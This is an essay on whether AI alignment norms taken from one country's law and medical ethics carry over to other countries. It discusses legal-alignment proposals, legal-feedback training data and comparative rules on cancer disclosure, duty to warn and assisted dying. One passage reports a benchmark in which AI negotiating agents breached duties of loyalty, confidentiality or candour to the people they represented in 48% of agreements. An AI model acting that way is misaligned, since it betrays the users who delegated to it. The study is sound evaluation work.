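# Do alignment norms drawn from one country's law and medical ethics transfer to other countries and cultures?

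## What does it mean to take an AI system's norms from law and medical ethics?

People ask AI assistants some questions whose legal and ethical answers depend on where they live. A woman with terminal cancer might ask whether her doctor may prescribe a drug to end her life. A doctor may do so in the Netherlands under conditions set by statute, but would commit a crime by doing so in Poland. In the United States the answer varies by state, since Oregon permits the practice and most other states do not. A jurisdiction is a territory or community under one legal system, and it can be smaller than a country, as Oregon is. An assistant whose norms come mainly from one jurisdiction may give answers that are wrong in another.

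Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people want, or ought to want. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, divides it into the normative problem of choosing the values or rules a system should follow and the technical problem of making the system follow them. Solving one does not solve the other, because a system can follow a bad rule faithfully or state a good rule and still break it.

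Developers mostly decide for themselves which norms their AI systems should follow. They write a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and during training people or other models grade the system's answers against it. Kolt and colleagues object that companies write these documents without much public input and that the documents give little guidance when two principles conflict. They propose legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, reason by legal methods, or copy legal structures. The norms would then come from a normative corpus, a body of statutes, court decisions, professional codes and cases. As a small precedent, Anthropic's first constitution for Claude borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

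### Why law and medicine attract researchers

Much of law's appeal as a source of norms comes from its cases. People bring real disputes to court, and each decision clarifies a little more of what a rule means. By comparison, Kolt and colleagues point out, a developer's guidance on a principle like fairness may consist of a few short scenarios. Judges and officials also have to give reasons for their decisions, which outsiders can use to check them. In American administrative law, the legality of an agency's decision can depend on the reasons the agency gave for it.

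Legal duties vary with the role a person holds. A lawyer owes different things to her client, her firm and the courts, and has to keep these duties from conflicting. An AI system that negotiates purchases for a consumer would likewise work under different rules from one used inside a government agency. Legislatures also amend and repeal laws, and judges reinterpret them, so the norms an AI system is aligned to can change without a developer rewriting them. This advantage is limited because law often lags behind technology, as Kolt and colleagues concede, and because someone would still have to keep the system's legal materials up to date.

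In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) calls for a "law-first approach" to alignment and contrasts this with earlier writing that treated law as a way to police AI from outside.

Medicine has comparable materials in its professional codes, published ethics cases and court decisions on malpractice. The idea of using a professional code this way predates current models. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) proposed it for software that does archivists' work. The system would start from an archivists' code of ethics and learn only within the limits the code sets. Codes suit this purpose because they are public and people can read them, unlike a neural network's weights. The argument applies to doctors with little change, though a code alone is short and general, and cases supply the detail.

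### Content, methods and structures

Kolt and colleagues describe three pathways from law to AI design. On the legal content pathway, an AI system follows the legal rules that would bind a human doing the same job, whether or not those rules formally apply to software. A coding agent building a website would check licences before copying images. A diagnostic system would meet the standard of care, the level of care that courts require of a professional. It would also respect informed consent, a patient's agreement to treatment after hearing what the law or professional code obliges the doctor to tell them.

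Legal methods apply where the rules are vague or don't cover a case. Suppose a system is instructed to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to use public information to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. A judge interpreting such a vague instruction would ask what purpose it serves and look for precedent, an earlier decision that has authority in similar cases. The proposal is that an AI system should do the same, though Kolt and colleagues admit that current systems cannot make the more demanding judgments this involves.

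The pathway of legal structures borrows the arrangements law uses to make people trustworthy to one another. Agency law applies when one person, the agent, acts with authority for another, the principal. A fiduciary duty requires someone in a position of trust to act in the other person's best interests and not for personal gain. An assistant built this way would stay within the authority its user gave it, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when an instruction is unclear. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the duty of loyalty to an example in OpenAI's Model Spec, in which a model declines to give information about a competitor's product, and finds the outcome unsatisfactory. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains the same duty with the example of a doctor, whom the law requires to be loyal because the patient lacks the knowledge to check the doctor's advice.

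These norms don't cover all of ethics, and Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound. Many questions fall outside the law, and a system could obey every statute and still treat people badly.

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which courts impose liability, and a person commits it by causing harm through a lack of reasonable care. Kolt and colleagues mention it among the wrongs that legal alignment could help to prevent. In one respect, it suits AI systems better than many crimes do, because those crimes depend on what the offender intended, and intent is awkward to apply to software. A court that judges negligence compares conduct with a standard of care, so designers could apply the test to a system's output without deciding whether the system intends anything. But "reasonable care" means little until somebody establishes what a careful doctor would have done, and courts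 establish that from expert witnesses, local practice and their own earlier decisions. A designer who adopts negligence as a target therefore still has to choose which doctors and courts to follow.

### How a court opinion becomes a training signal

Most work on this step comes from John Nay, who heads the company Norm Ai. Nay (2025), in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, starts from the difference between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the outcome in advance, while a standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves it to a later judgment on the facts. Programmers can code even simple rules inconsistently. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each turned simple speed limits into code, and their programs issued markedly different numbers and types of traffic citations on the same driving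 data. Nay argues that standards extend better to situations nobody foresaw, and that a model can learn them from the record of how courts applied them.

In the 2023 paper, Nay tried this with fiduciary duty. Fastcase, a legal data company, exported more than 18,000 opinions from US federal district courts and state courts, dated January 2018 to December 2022, that mentioned a breach of the duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed it most extensively. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then rewrote each opinion as a sequence of steps. Each step held a situation, an action and a "legal reward", which was the court's view of the action, labelled positive, negative or unsure. In one step, a company retirement plan was large enough to bargain for the cheapest class of fund shares, but the bank that sponsored it left employees in a more expensive class with the same service, so the reward was negative.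 The model also reviewed its own output, and Nay dropped the opinions where its confidence was low. Just over 500 remained, with a median of seven steps each.

For the test, Nay hid the reward and asked models to predict it from the situation and the action. Positive and negative outcomes were roughly equally common, so a model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%. OpenAI's latest model at the time scored 78%, its predecessor 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 27%.

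Those models are long obsolete, and the results were provisional even then. The model with the best score had written the labels, and paralegals had not finished checking them. In the sample that the paper prints, three of the six situations open with what the plaintiffs allege, which largely reveals the answer. Nay used the data only to test models and planned to train them on it later, an approach called reinforcement learning with legal feedback. The conversion also keeps the facts and the verdict but loses much of the reasoning that makes court opinions attractive as a source, because Nay instructed the model to leave out material such as the discussion of other cases.

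The same format would fit medicine. Nay notes that the fiduciary standard also applies there and points to the American Medical Association's code of ethics. A code of that kind could supply the general duty, and cases could show how it applies. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had recommended an operation on a young man's spine without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about 1%. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant, even if the patient does not ask. In a training set, the situation would be the proposed operation, the action would be the surgeon's silence, and the reward would be negative. That one-word label would omit the fact that the court only sent the case back for a new trial. Other American courts measure the duty by what doctors customarily tell their patients, so a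 corpus drawn from the United States alone would contain two answers to the question of which risks doctors must disclose.

Being able to recognise a breach of duty also doesn't ensure that a model will avoid one. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had AI agents negotiate for people over such things as refunds, bills and deposits, and checked their conduct against five duties from agency law: loyalty, obedience to the authority given, confidentiality, candour and diligence. The benchmark combines 252 situations with seven tactics by the other side, giving 1,764 scenarios. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 96%. The task was feasible, since simple rule-based agents succeeded without breaching the duties behind the headline score in 92% of cases. Liu tried remedies on one model, and neither better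 prompting nor a guard written in code helped much. Because Liu had fixed the duties in advance, the normative problem of choosing them was already solved, but the technical problem of getting models to follow them remained.

### What a model takes from a corpus

Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, questions whether learning norms from a corpus yields ethics at all in fields such as law and medicine. The paper is philosophical and reports no experiments. By "corpus", Rathje means the general text on which developers train language models, which gives no special place to statutes or medical codes. Models absorb norms, including prejudices, from that text by induction, and developers then correct them with ratings from human evaluators. People also learn from example and social approval, but they hear reasons too, and can use them to break with a harmful custom. Rathje calls this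 capacity an "ethical compass", leaves open whether a model could develop one, and warns that models without it will tend to conserve a society's traditions, including the bad ones.

In Kantian ethics, a person's worth cannot be compared, whereas principles of fair distribution compare what different groups have. Rathje hypothesizes that a model that learns to correct for group disadvantage may also start comparing the worth of people, for instance when it ranks patients for scarce treatment in a disaster. Rathje adds that a high score on a large set of test questions cannot rule this out, because one counterexample is enough to show that the model does not hold the Kantian principle. The paper proposes that human experts look for such counterexamples in boundary cases.

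This is conjecture about what happens inside models, but it is a useful warning about corpora. Judges write down their reasons, so a legal corpus could supply some of what Rathje finds missing if the pipeline keeps those reasons. Nay's pipeline largely did not keep them. The worry about tradition is more serious when the corpus comes from a single country, because the model then conserves that country's traditions.

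### Three questions inside the word "transfer"

Transferring norms means using norms from one country's corpus of law and medical ethics in another country. A transfer can succeed in some respects and fail in others.

The question of transfer may concern a norm's content, such as whether a doctor in Warsaw who followed the *Canterbury* rule on disclosing risks would act lawfully and well by Polish norms. Legislatures have long taken rules and whole codes from abroad, and comparative lawyers call these borrowings legal transplants. Whether a borrowed rule fits depends on the law and institutions around it.

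Transfer may also concern the method of reasoning. In common law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, court precedents bind later courts; in civil law systems, such as those of France and Poland, comprehensive codes are the main source of law. A model that has learned to argue from one decided case to the next might reason oddly from a code, even if it is given the right one. Checking its verdicts might not expose the fault, because two systems could agree on every familiar case and disagree on a new one. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of moral judgments by people and language models, separates agreement on the verdict from agreement on the grounds for it, and cautions that a model's stated grounds may not be what produced its answer. Corpus swapping, the proposal to keep the general system and replace one country's normative corpus with another's,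 assumes that the method of reasoning will transfer even where the content does not.

A rule can appeal to people over whom it has no authority. A Polish patient may find the *Canterbury* rule sensible, but an American court has no power over a Polish hospital. Kolt and colleagues base much of their case for law on the procedures a political community uses to make it, and people outside that community took no part in those procedures. A law can also have authority and still be bad, as the statutes that once upheld slavery were. When a dispute involves several jurisdictions, courts use choice-of-law rules to decide whose law applies. For AI systems, Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the law of the place where the system operates and the law of the places where its developer or user is. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

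## Do a country's norms have authority over people outside it?

A court opinion from Washington, D.C., is just as detailed and well argued when a doctor in Warsaw reads it. But supporters of legal alignment also recommend law because of who makes it, and that reason is harder to apply to people in other countries.

### The argument from public institutions

The argument appears in Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2023) and again in Kolt and colleagues and Boeglin. Put together as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

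1. AI systems affect many people, who disagree about which norms the systems should follow.
2. When people disagree, a norm has a claim on them if it comes from public institutions that answer to them.
3. In a democracy under the rule of law, legislatures, agencies and courts are institutions of this kind.
4. AI companies are not, and neither are annotators, the people whom companies pay to rate a model's answers.
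5. So law has a better claim to supply an AI system's norms than company specifications or annotators' preferences.

Kolt and colleagues defend the third premise by pointing out that ordinary people can take part in law by writing to legislators, commenting on draft regulations and serving on juries. A society that cannot agree on whether an act is right often still has a formal process for deciding whether it is lawful. Nay puts more weight on the fourth premise. Developers may learn something about what people value from surveys and labelled ethical judgments, but no authoritative body has combined those views into one answer, whereas a court can end a dispute about law by issuing an opinion. Boeglin thinks statutes have a stronger claim than court precedents or agency regulations.

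None of them thinks that law expresses the popular will perfectly. Nay grants that it partly reflects who happened to hold power, and Boeglin mentions gerrymandered districts, presidents who lost the national vote and an unelected Supreme Court. But the argument only requires law to do better than the alternatives, and within a democracy it usually does. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, objects in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that a company that writes its model's constitution alone is asking the public to trust it with political choices.

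"Legitimacy", the usual word for what law has and companies lack, has two meanings in this literature. An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has a right to make rules for people, and in the sociological sense if those people believe it has that right. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the sociological sense and treats legitimacy as a separate goal from alignment, since the public may reject a system that works well. The second premise is about legitimacy in the moral sense, because it concerns whose norms a developer may rightly build into a system that other people must live with.

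### At the border

Suppose a hospital in Warsaw uses an assistant whose norms come from American cases. The hospital's patients do not vote for American legislators or serve on American juries. To them, American tort law resembles a company's specification, because it was written by strangers who do not answer to them. That objection to the company's specification therefore applies to American law too. A patient who clicked "agree" on the company's terms of service has at least weakly consented to them, but she has not consented to American law.

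Participation cannot be the only source of law's authority, though. A Polish tourist in Oregon has to obey Oregon's laws without having voted on them, and so do the state's children and foreign residents. A common explanation is that a state may make rules for everyone in its territory because it also protects them and opens its courts to them. This covers the tourist but not a patient who never leaves Warsaw, since selling a model to her hospital gives her neither a vote in the United States nor the protection of its courts.

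American law might still be a better source for the Polish hospital than a company's specification, since judges have tested it in real disputes. That suggests the norms are good, as those in a foreign textbook might also be, but it doesn't show that anyone had the right to choose them for Polish patients. Abiri accepts a similar limit on sociological legitimacy, acknowledging that each political community produces legal legitimacy through its own institutions, so no single design will be recognized everywhere.

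### "Whose law?"

In 2022 Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar who later contributed to Kolt and colleagues' survey, proposed "law-following AI", systems designed to comply rigorously with a defined set of human laws. One reader asked online whose laws those would be. Applying American privacy law in Europe would remove protections that Europeans have under the EU's data protection regulation, while European copyright and patent law would, in the reader's opinion, be a step back for Americans. A system that followed only its home country's law would also have trouble operating abroad. The reader suggested an international agreement built on existing human rights treaties.

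O'Keefe agreed that the problem was real and suggested, as a practical first step, developing AI that can interpret and apply any legal system it is given. Someone would still have to decide which system to give it. O'Keefe saw that as a policy question that nobody was close to settling, since even ordinary internet disputes raise contested questions of jurisdiction. There was also a risk that companies would choose whichever law suited them best. This proposal doesn't resolve the authority question, because being able to apply both Polish and American law gives a model no more right to apply either one to a particular patient.

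One of Nay's readers noted that people used to secular Western law might object to a system aligned with Sharia, and that Americans and Chinese people might dislike each other's laws. The reader thought common ground would be easier to find in contract and property law than in the law of marriage or religion. Nay called this a good subject for research and offered no solution. Another reader pointed out that laws on issues such as reproductive rights conflict even within a country, and denied that law was the only legitimate source of values. Nay replied that democratic law is far from perfect, but that no other process would win enough acceptance to guide AI on questions that affect a whole society.

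In the same discussions, Nay gave a reason for preferring law to ethics that also counts against exporting law. An ethical theory can guide an assistant that serves one person, because that person can choose the theory. But Nay argued that nobody has a way to choose one for a whole society. That would take something like an elected ethics council whose decisions everyone affected would respect, and no such council has chosen American law for the rest of the world.

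### Is a correct norm correct everywhere?

One defense of transfer is that a norm can be right regardless of who enacted it. The *Canterbury* court reasoned that doctors must disclose risks because adults have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, and nothing in that reasoning is specific to Americans. A Polish doctor can find the opinion convincing and act on it, as she might act on good advice from a colleague. Judges sometimes cite foreign decisions this way, as persuasive but not binding.

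This defence gives up most of the original argument. If a norm has authority because it is correct, it no longer matters that a public institution produced it, and a correct principle in a company's specification has just as good a claim. Developers would also need a way to tell which norms are correct. Relying on law was supposed to make that unnecessary, because law settles what to do while people still disagree about what is right.

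Differences between countries' norms do not by themselves rule out the defence, because they do not prove moral relativism, the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a society's standards. Poland and the Netherlands treat assisted dying differently, but there may still be a correct answer, as there was when doctors disagreed about whether bloodletting cures fevers. Countries may also share a value but disagree about the facts. Two countries that want to spare patients needless harm may write different disclosure rules because they disagree about how patients take bad news. A statute is also an unreliable guide to a society's moral beliefs, since legislators sometimes permit what they think is wrong because a ban would work badly.

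A more careful relativist would argue that some disagreements persist among informed and thoughtful people, and that the best explanation is that no common standard exists. This argument deserves an answer, but the relativist has to compare that explanation with others, such as self-interest, religious commitment or unequal power, and cannot do so just by listing statutes that differ between countries.

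A country's norms have no authority outside its borders, whether or not moral relativism is true. Even if American judges had discovered part of a true morality, that would not give them authority in Warsaw. If relativism is true, the American rule may not even be correct there.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that AI developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and don't need to find out which morality is true. Even if someone found the true moral theory, some people would still reasonably reject it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's values on everyone else.

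Gabriel discusses three ways of finding fair principles. Developers could look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons; human rights are the main candidate. Developers could also use John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position or beliefs they will have. Or they could use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision, for example by voting.

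None of these methods readily leads to one country's body of norms. People behind the veil of ignorance would not know whether they were Polish or American, so they would have little reason to pick American tort law for both countries. More plausibly, they would secure protection against serious harms and let each community settle the rest. A worldwide vote would let large countries outvote small ones, and somebody would first have to decide who votes and on which questions. An overlapping consensus is more promising, but it yields general principles. People in many countries might agree that doctors should be honest with patients without agreeing that a surgeon must mention a 1% risk of paralysis. Gabriel's approach could therefore justify some norms across borders, but without the detail that made law attractive.

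### When the receiving country adopts the norm

A foreign norm gains authority more easily if the receiving country adopts it itself. Poland's parliament could copy the *Canterbury* rule into a statute, and the rule would then bind Polish doctors as Polish law. Abiri would also accept rules from agencies, municipal bodies, industry codes that a regulator supervises, and professional bodies with public duties. The body must represent people credibly, work in the open, and either act on what the public proposes or explain why not. Abiri warns that public participation becomes merely ceremonial without these conditions. A hospital that only buys an American system has not adopted its norms in this sense, because a purchase is not a public procedure.

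If Poland adopts the rule, that fully answers the objection, but the rule's authority then comes entirely from Poland, and the American court has only supplied a draft. The Polish public may also need new reasons for the rule. Abiri argues that people accept rules more readily when the explanation comes in a form they already trust, which may be a reasoned judgment in one country and an expert report in another.

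Poland's parliament would also face practical difficulties. It can debate one rule on disclosure, but not each of the hundreds of court opinions from which a model might learn what "reasonable care" means. It could instead declare that Polish AI systems should follow American cases on some subject. But the law's ability to change, though an advantage in America, would then cause trouble in Poland. When American judges changed the rule, either the Polish version would go out of date or foreign judges would in effect be making law for Poland.

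Boeglin and Abiri would let the receiving country help shape the norms as well as consent to them. Boeglin notes that some European governments already want AI attuned to their own values, and suggests that developers could tune systems differently for each jurisdiction. Abiri proposes that national or municipal forums could write a common set of rules for models used worldwide, to which each community would add its own. These proposals respect the limit of a country's authority at its border because they don't transfer one country's norms as a package. But they also bring in the bad parts of local law, and Boeglin is uneasy about countries that embrace racial, religious or sex discrimination.

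### Borrowing methods without authority

A developer could also adopt the methods of foreign law without its rules. Looking for the purpose of an instruction or comparing a new case with old ones does not require a legislature's permission. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Nicholas Caputo argues that law and alignment have the same structure, so techniques from one may well work in the other. Kolt and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues that applied canons of interpretation, the traditional maxims for reading legal texts, to the principles in an AI constitution, which no legislature had enacted. The experiment also borrowed techniques that administrative agencies use to refine their rules.

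If legal methods work on a text that a company wrote, as in that example, then using them is no reason to replace the text with law. The methods may make a model more consistent and its reasoning easier to check, but the complaint that the text's authors are unaccountable remains. Caputo does not claim otherwise, and says that both fields have to secure democratic representation.

Legal methods are also not fully neutral. Textualists read a statute by its plain meaning and purposivists by the aim behind it, and the two can reach opposite results from the same words. Kolt and colleagues accordingly list the interpretive method among the choices a designer has to make. Precedent depends on a hierarchy of courts, in which a lower court follows a higher one even when it finds the earlier decision poorly reasoned. Without that hierarchy, a precedent is only an example, and a model needs some other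 basis for deciding which examples to follow.

### Law and codes without democratic origins

The argument from public institutions also has gaps within the United States, one of which is medical ethics. The American Medical Association is a private body of doctors, and patients do not elect the people who write its code. In democratic terms, the code is therefore closer to a company's specification than to a statute. It gains some public standing when courts or licensing boards rely on it. Doctors' expertise is a good reason to take the code seriously, but it is different from the reason that Nay, Kolt and colleagues, and Boeglin give for law.

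The argument has a larger gap when it comes to states that are not democracies. Kolt and colleagues and Boeglin explicitly limit it to democratic countries, and Nay speaks of "democratically endorsed" law. The argument therefore gives a user in China no reason to prefer Chinese law to an AI company's specification. It gives her no reason to prefer American law either, because she had no part in making it. One of Nay's critics remarked that developers can only use law as it exists, not an idealised democratic version. Nay had listed the spread of democracy among the things that would help, but a developer cannot wait for that.

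People in such states may accept a law partly because of its legal form, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the government had a right to impose it. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) in which putting policies into legal form made them seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even without rights guarantees or independent courts. This held even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Similar doubts arise in democracies wherever a minority has little influence over the laws that govern it.

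Local law still matters to the user in such a state, because she can be fined or imprisoned for breaking it. An assistant should be able to tell her accurately what the law forbids. It can do so without adopting the law as a norm for its own conduct, much as a foreign lawyer can explain a statute she would never defend.

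## How far do the rules of medical ethics differ between countries?

If doctors everywhere followed the same rules, it would matter little whose rules an AI system had learned. To test whether they do, it is enough to ask in one case whether a doctor may keep a diagnosis from a patient at his family's request. The patient has incurable cancer. He is competent, meaning that he can understand his situation and make his own decisions, and he hasn't said whether he wants to know what is wrong with him. His wife and children ask the doctor not to tell him because they are afraid he will lose hope.

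### England and the United States

In England, doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk, with a narrow exception. The leading judgment is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish appeal that English courts also follow. An obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician's policy was not to mention this risk, because she expected women who knew of it to ask for a caesarean. Under the older *Bolam* test, a doctor was not negligent if she acted as a responsible body of doctors would. The Supreme Court dropped that test for the disclosure of risks. A risk is now material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

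Patients can still say they would rather not know. The court also kept a "therapeutic exception", which lets a doctor withhold a risk if she reasonably believes that hearing it would seriously damage the patient's health. She may not use it to steer the patient away from a choice she thinks unwise.

*Montgomery* concerns the risks of treatment. *Decision making and consent* (2020), issued by the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, addresses the family's request more directly. It lists diagnosis and prognosis among the things patients usually need to know. Under this guidance, doctors should not withhold information that a patient needs for a decision because someone close to him asks them to. There is an exception for information that would cause the patient serious harm, but distress or a refusal of treatment does not count as serious harm, and a doctor considering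 withholding information should take legal advice. The family's fear that the man will lose hope would not normally be enough. The Council had given broadly similar advice in 1998, before the law changed.

American states are split roughly evenly between the patient-based standard of *Canterbury v. Spence* and the physician-based standard of customary disclosure. Both standards grew out of disputes about treatment risks, and under neither is a family's request a sufficient reason for a doctor to stay silent. Under the patient-based standard, the man has a strong claim to hear the diagnosis, because he can hardly decide about chemotherapy without it.

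Under the physician-based standard, whether a doctor may withhold a diagnosis depends on what doctors customarily do at the time. In *What to Tell Cancer Patients*, Oken (1961) found that 90% of the doctors surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Novack and colleagues repeated the survey in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A doctor who helped a family keep the diagnosis from the patient would have met the customary standard in 1961 and would probably breach it now, although the legal test is the same. The American Medical Association's code is stricter than custom and treats withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent as unacceptable except in emergencies.

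American law still lets doctors withhold some information. The *Canterbury* court accepted a therapeutic exception too, and suggested that a doctor who relied on it might have to seek consent from a close relative. In *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), California's Supreme Court declined to require that doctors give life-expectancy statistics to a man with pancreatic cancer, so a doctor there may have to disclose the diagnosis but not volunteer the statistics.

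### Japan

Japanese courts have given doctors more discretion. In 1983 a woner went to hospital with stomach pain, and a specialist strongly suspected advanced gallbladder cancer. He told her that she had severe gallstones and needed an operation soon. She put off her admission for a trip to Singapore, later cancelled the admission without consulting him, and died that December. *Cancer Disclosure from Recent Medical Malpractice Cases in Japan* records that an appeal court in Nagoya left disclosure to the doctor's "rational discretion". In 1995 the Supreme Court of Japan also ruled against her family, because doctors in 1983 generally gave cancer patients a false diagnosis and this doctor barely knew her. The judges added that a doctor who gives a false diagnosis must take care that the patient still takes the illness seriously, and must consider telling the family the truth.

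Opinion was already changing by then. In *Suspected advanced gall bladder cancer, the obligation to disclose and medical discretion*, Uchida and Okada cite a newspaper survey in which most medical professionals said they would want to know if they had cancer. Uchida and Okada thought people might by then accept disclosure as a legal duty, but they defended the judgment because the events had happened 12 years earlier.

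The Supreme Court of Japan's 2002 decision comes closer to the family's request. In 1990 a doctor in Akita found that a 77-year-old man had terminal cancer and at most a year to live. When the man asked about his lungs, the doctor answered that an existing chest illness was getting worse. He wrote in the file that someone should speak to the family, but nobody at the hospital did, and the family learned of the cancer from another hospital months later. The man died without being told. The court upheld an award of 1.2 million yen. It held that doctors owe patients an explanation of the diagnosis, but that a doctor who decides against telling a terminal patient must at least contact relatives who are easy to reach, consider whether to tell them, and do so if appropriate. It based this duty on the patient's own interest in his family's care during the time he had left.

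This made telling the family a legal duty in such cases, but the doctor could still decide not to tell the patient. In *ガンの告知をめぐる一最高裁判決*, a commentary on the decision, Tsutagawa objects that the ruling lets doctors decide what is good for a competent man, and finds it strange that other people should know his condition when he does not. One judge dissented because he wanted the lower court to apply the medical standard of 1990 and give weight to an official manual of the time. The manual asked doctors to consider whether disclosure had a clear purpose, whether the patient and family could bear it, whether they trusted the staff, and whether the hospital could support the patient afterwards.

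A later case resembles the worked example more closely. In *損害賠償請求事件* (2007), a claim for damages before the Nagoya District Court, a man had terminal liver cancer that had spread to an adrenal gland. His doctor told him that he had large tumours that had spread and would kill him within months if untreated, but avoided the word "cancer". The man's wife and children thought he was too fragile to hear it and had asked the doctor not to tell him. They also opposed treatments with harsh side effects, but he accepted them. He died after one of these treatments, and the family sued. They argued that the doctors should have told him he had cancer and that, because he did not know, the family's decision about treatment should have taken priority over his. The court dismissed the claims. According to *未告知癌末患者病名是否違反說明義務*, a Chinese-language commentary, it found that the doctors had explained the treatment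 fully and that the family's decision did not take priority over the patient's autonomy.

A Japanese doctor could therefore have agreed to the family's request in 2002 if she judged silence best for the patient, but the family could not have taken over his treatment. Agreeing would be harder to defend today. Tsutagawa cites an estimate from the late 1990s that hospitals other than specialist cancer centres told only about 10% of patients their diagnosis. Nakamura's *末期がんの家族等への告知と個人の尊厳*, another commentary on the 2002 decision, describes a strong shift towards telling patients after 1990, but says this was not yet general practice in terminal cases. By 2016, Japan's National Cancer Center reported that about 94% of cancer patients in its hospital registry had been told their diagnosis. Japanese judges look to the medical practice of the time, so this shift affects the law even if no court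 overrules the older decisions.

### Mainland China

The Chinese rule is in the tort book of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since January 2021. Article 1219 requires medical staff to explain the illness and the treatment to the patient. For surgery and for special examinations or treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain the patient's express consent. If explaining this to the patient is "impossible or inappropriate", staff must explain it to close relatives and obtain their consent instead.

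How a doctor should answer the family depends mainly on the word "inappropriate", which the article does not define. It could cover only patients whom the explanation would harm medically, which is close to the English exception, or it could let a doctor treat the family's fears as reason enough not to tell the patient. Either way, the doctor must still judge that telling the patient would be inappropriate, so the family's request is not enough by itself.

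The statutes have shifted towards informing the patient. A 1998 law let doctors inform either the patient or the family, whereas the code gives priority to informing the patient. Article 13 of the *Regulations on Prevention and Handling of Health Care Disputes* also directs staff to explain the illness to the patient.

Practice has changed less. Li, Walker and Nie (2025), in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities*, describe a family-oriented approach as widely used in China. Families may control what a patient learns and decide on treatment without asking what he would want. Zhai (2025) discusses a woman who died because her medical wishes were ignored, and warns that relatives do not always act in a patient's interests. *Advance Directives in China's Mainland* finds that the Civil Code and the doctors' code of ethics provide a basis for respecting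 wishes a patient states in advance, but that courts and hospitals rarely apply it.

A Chinese doctor would therefore probably agree to the family's request, and may well have spoken to them first, although it is unclear whether Article 1219 allows this. A model trained on Chinese statutes would learn to speak to the patient first, while one trained on Chinese hospital records would learn to start with the family.

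### When a patient threatens someone

Confidentiality produces a sharper conflict. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the facts, that may mean warning the victim or calling the police.

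In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), by contrast, the Texas Supreme Court refused to create a duty to warn. The state's confidentiality statute at the time allowed but did not require therapists to inform medical or police personnel, and it did not permit them to warn the potential victim. A therapist who did so, as *Tarasoff* may require in California, would have risked breaching confidentiality in Texas.

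English law generally permits disclosure without imposing *Tarasoff*'s duty. In *W v Egdell* (1990), the Court of Appeal sided with a psychiatrist who had passed on a report about a dangerous patient against the patient's wishes. Professional guidance can require more of doctors than the courts do. Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, reported that the General Medical Council's revised confidentiality guidance made it clearer when doctors need to disclose in the public interest. In France, a doctor who breaks medical secrecy commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, unless an exception applies. One exception lets health professionals inform the authorities about a dangerous patient who has a weapon or has said he intends to get one.

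### Assisted dying

Places that permit assisted dying differ on who qualifies and who may carry it out. Oregon requires a terminal illness expected to cause death within six months, and patients must take the drug themselves. Dutch law requires a voluntary and well-considered request and unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. It does not require a terminal illness, and it allows a doctor to give the fatal drug. In Switzerland, helping someone die by suicide is a crime only if the helper has a selfish motive, and the helper need not be a doctor.

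Japan has no such statute. Article 202 of its Penal Code punishes assisting a suicide, or killing a person at his request, with six months to seven years in prison, according to *法的問題に関する解説*, the Japanese Society for Palliative Medicine's legal commentary for doctors. The Japanese debate also uses a different concept, *anraku-shi*, which is the usual translation of "euthanasia" but literally means "peaceful death". According to Hayashi and Kitamura (2002), it puts more weight on relieving suffering and less on the patient's own decision than "euthanasia" does, and it covers acts that people in Western countries would not call euthanasia.

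### Four kinds of difference

Some of these differences are about where to set a threshold. English and Japanese judges both accept that a doctor may withhold information to protect a patient, but they disagree about how much harm justifies it. The General Medical Council does not count ordinary distress as enough, while the Japanese court in 1995 accepted the risk of a psychological blow that might interfere with treatment. Oregon's six-month limit is also a threshold. If the local threshold is clear, a developer can in principle adjust a system to it without changing how the system reasons.

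California and France both value confidentiality and safety, but they have different rules on warning a person whom a patient has threatened. A therapist who gives the warning may be meeting a legal duty in California but committing an offence in France. An AI model that compromised between the two rules, perhaps by hinting at the danger, could fail to meet the duty in California and still breach confidentiality in France.

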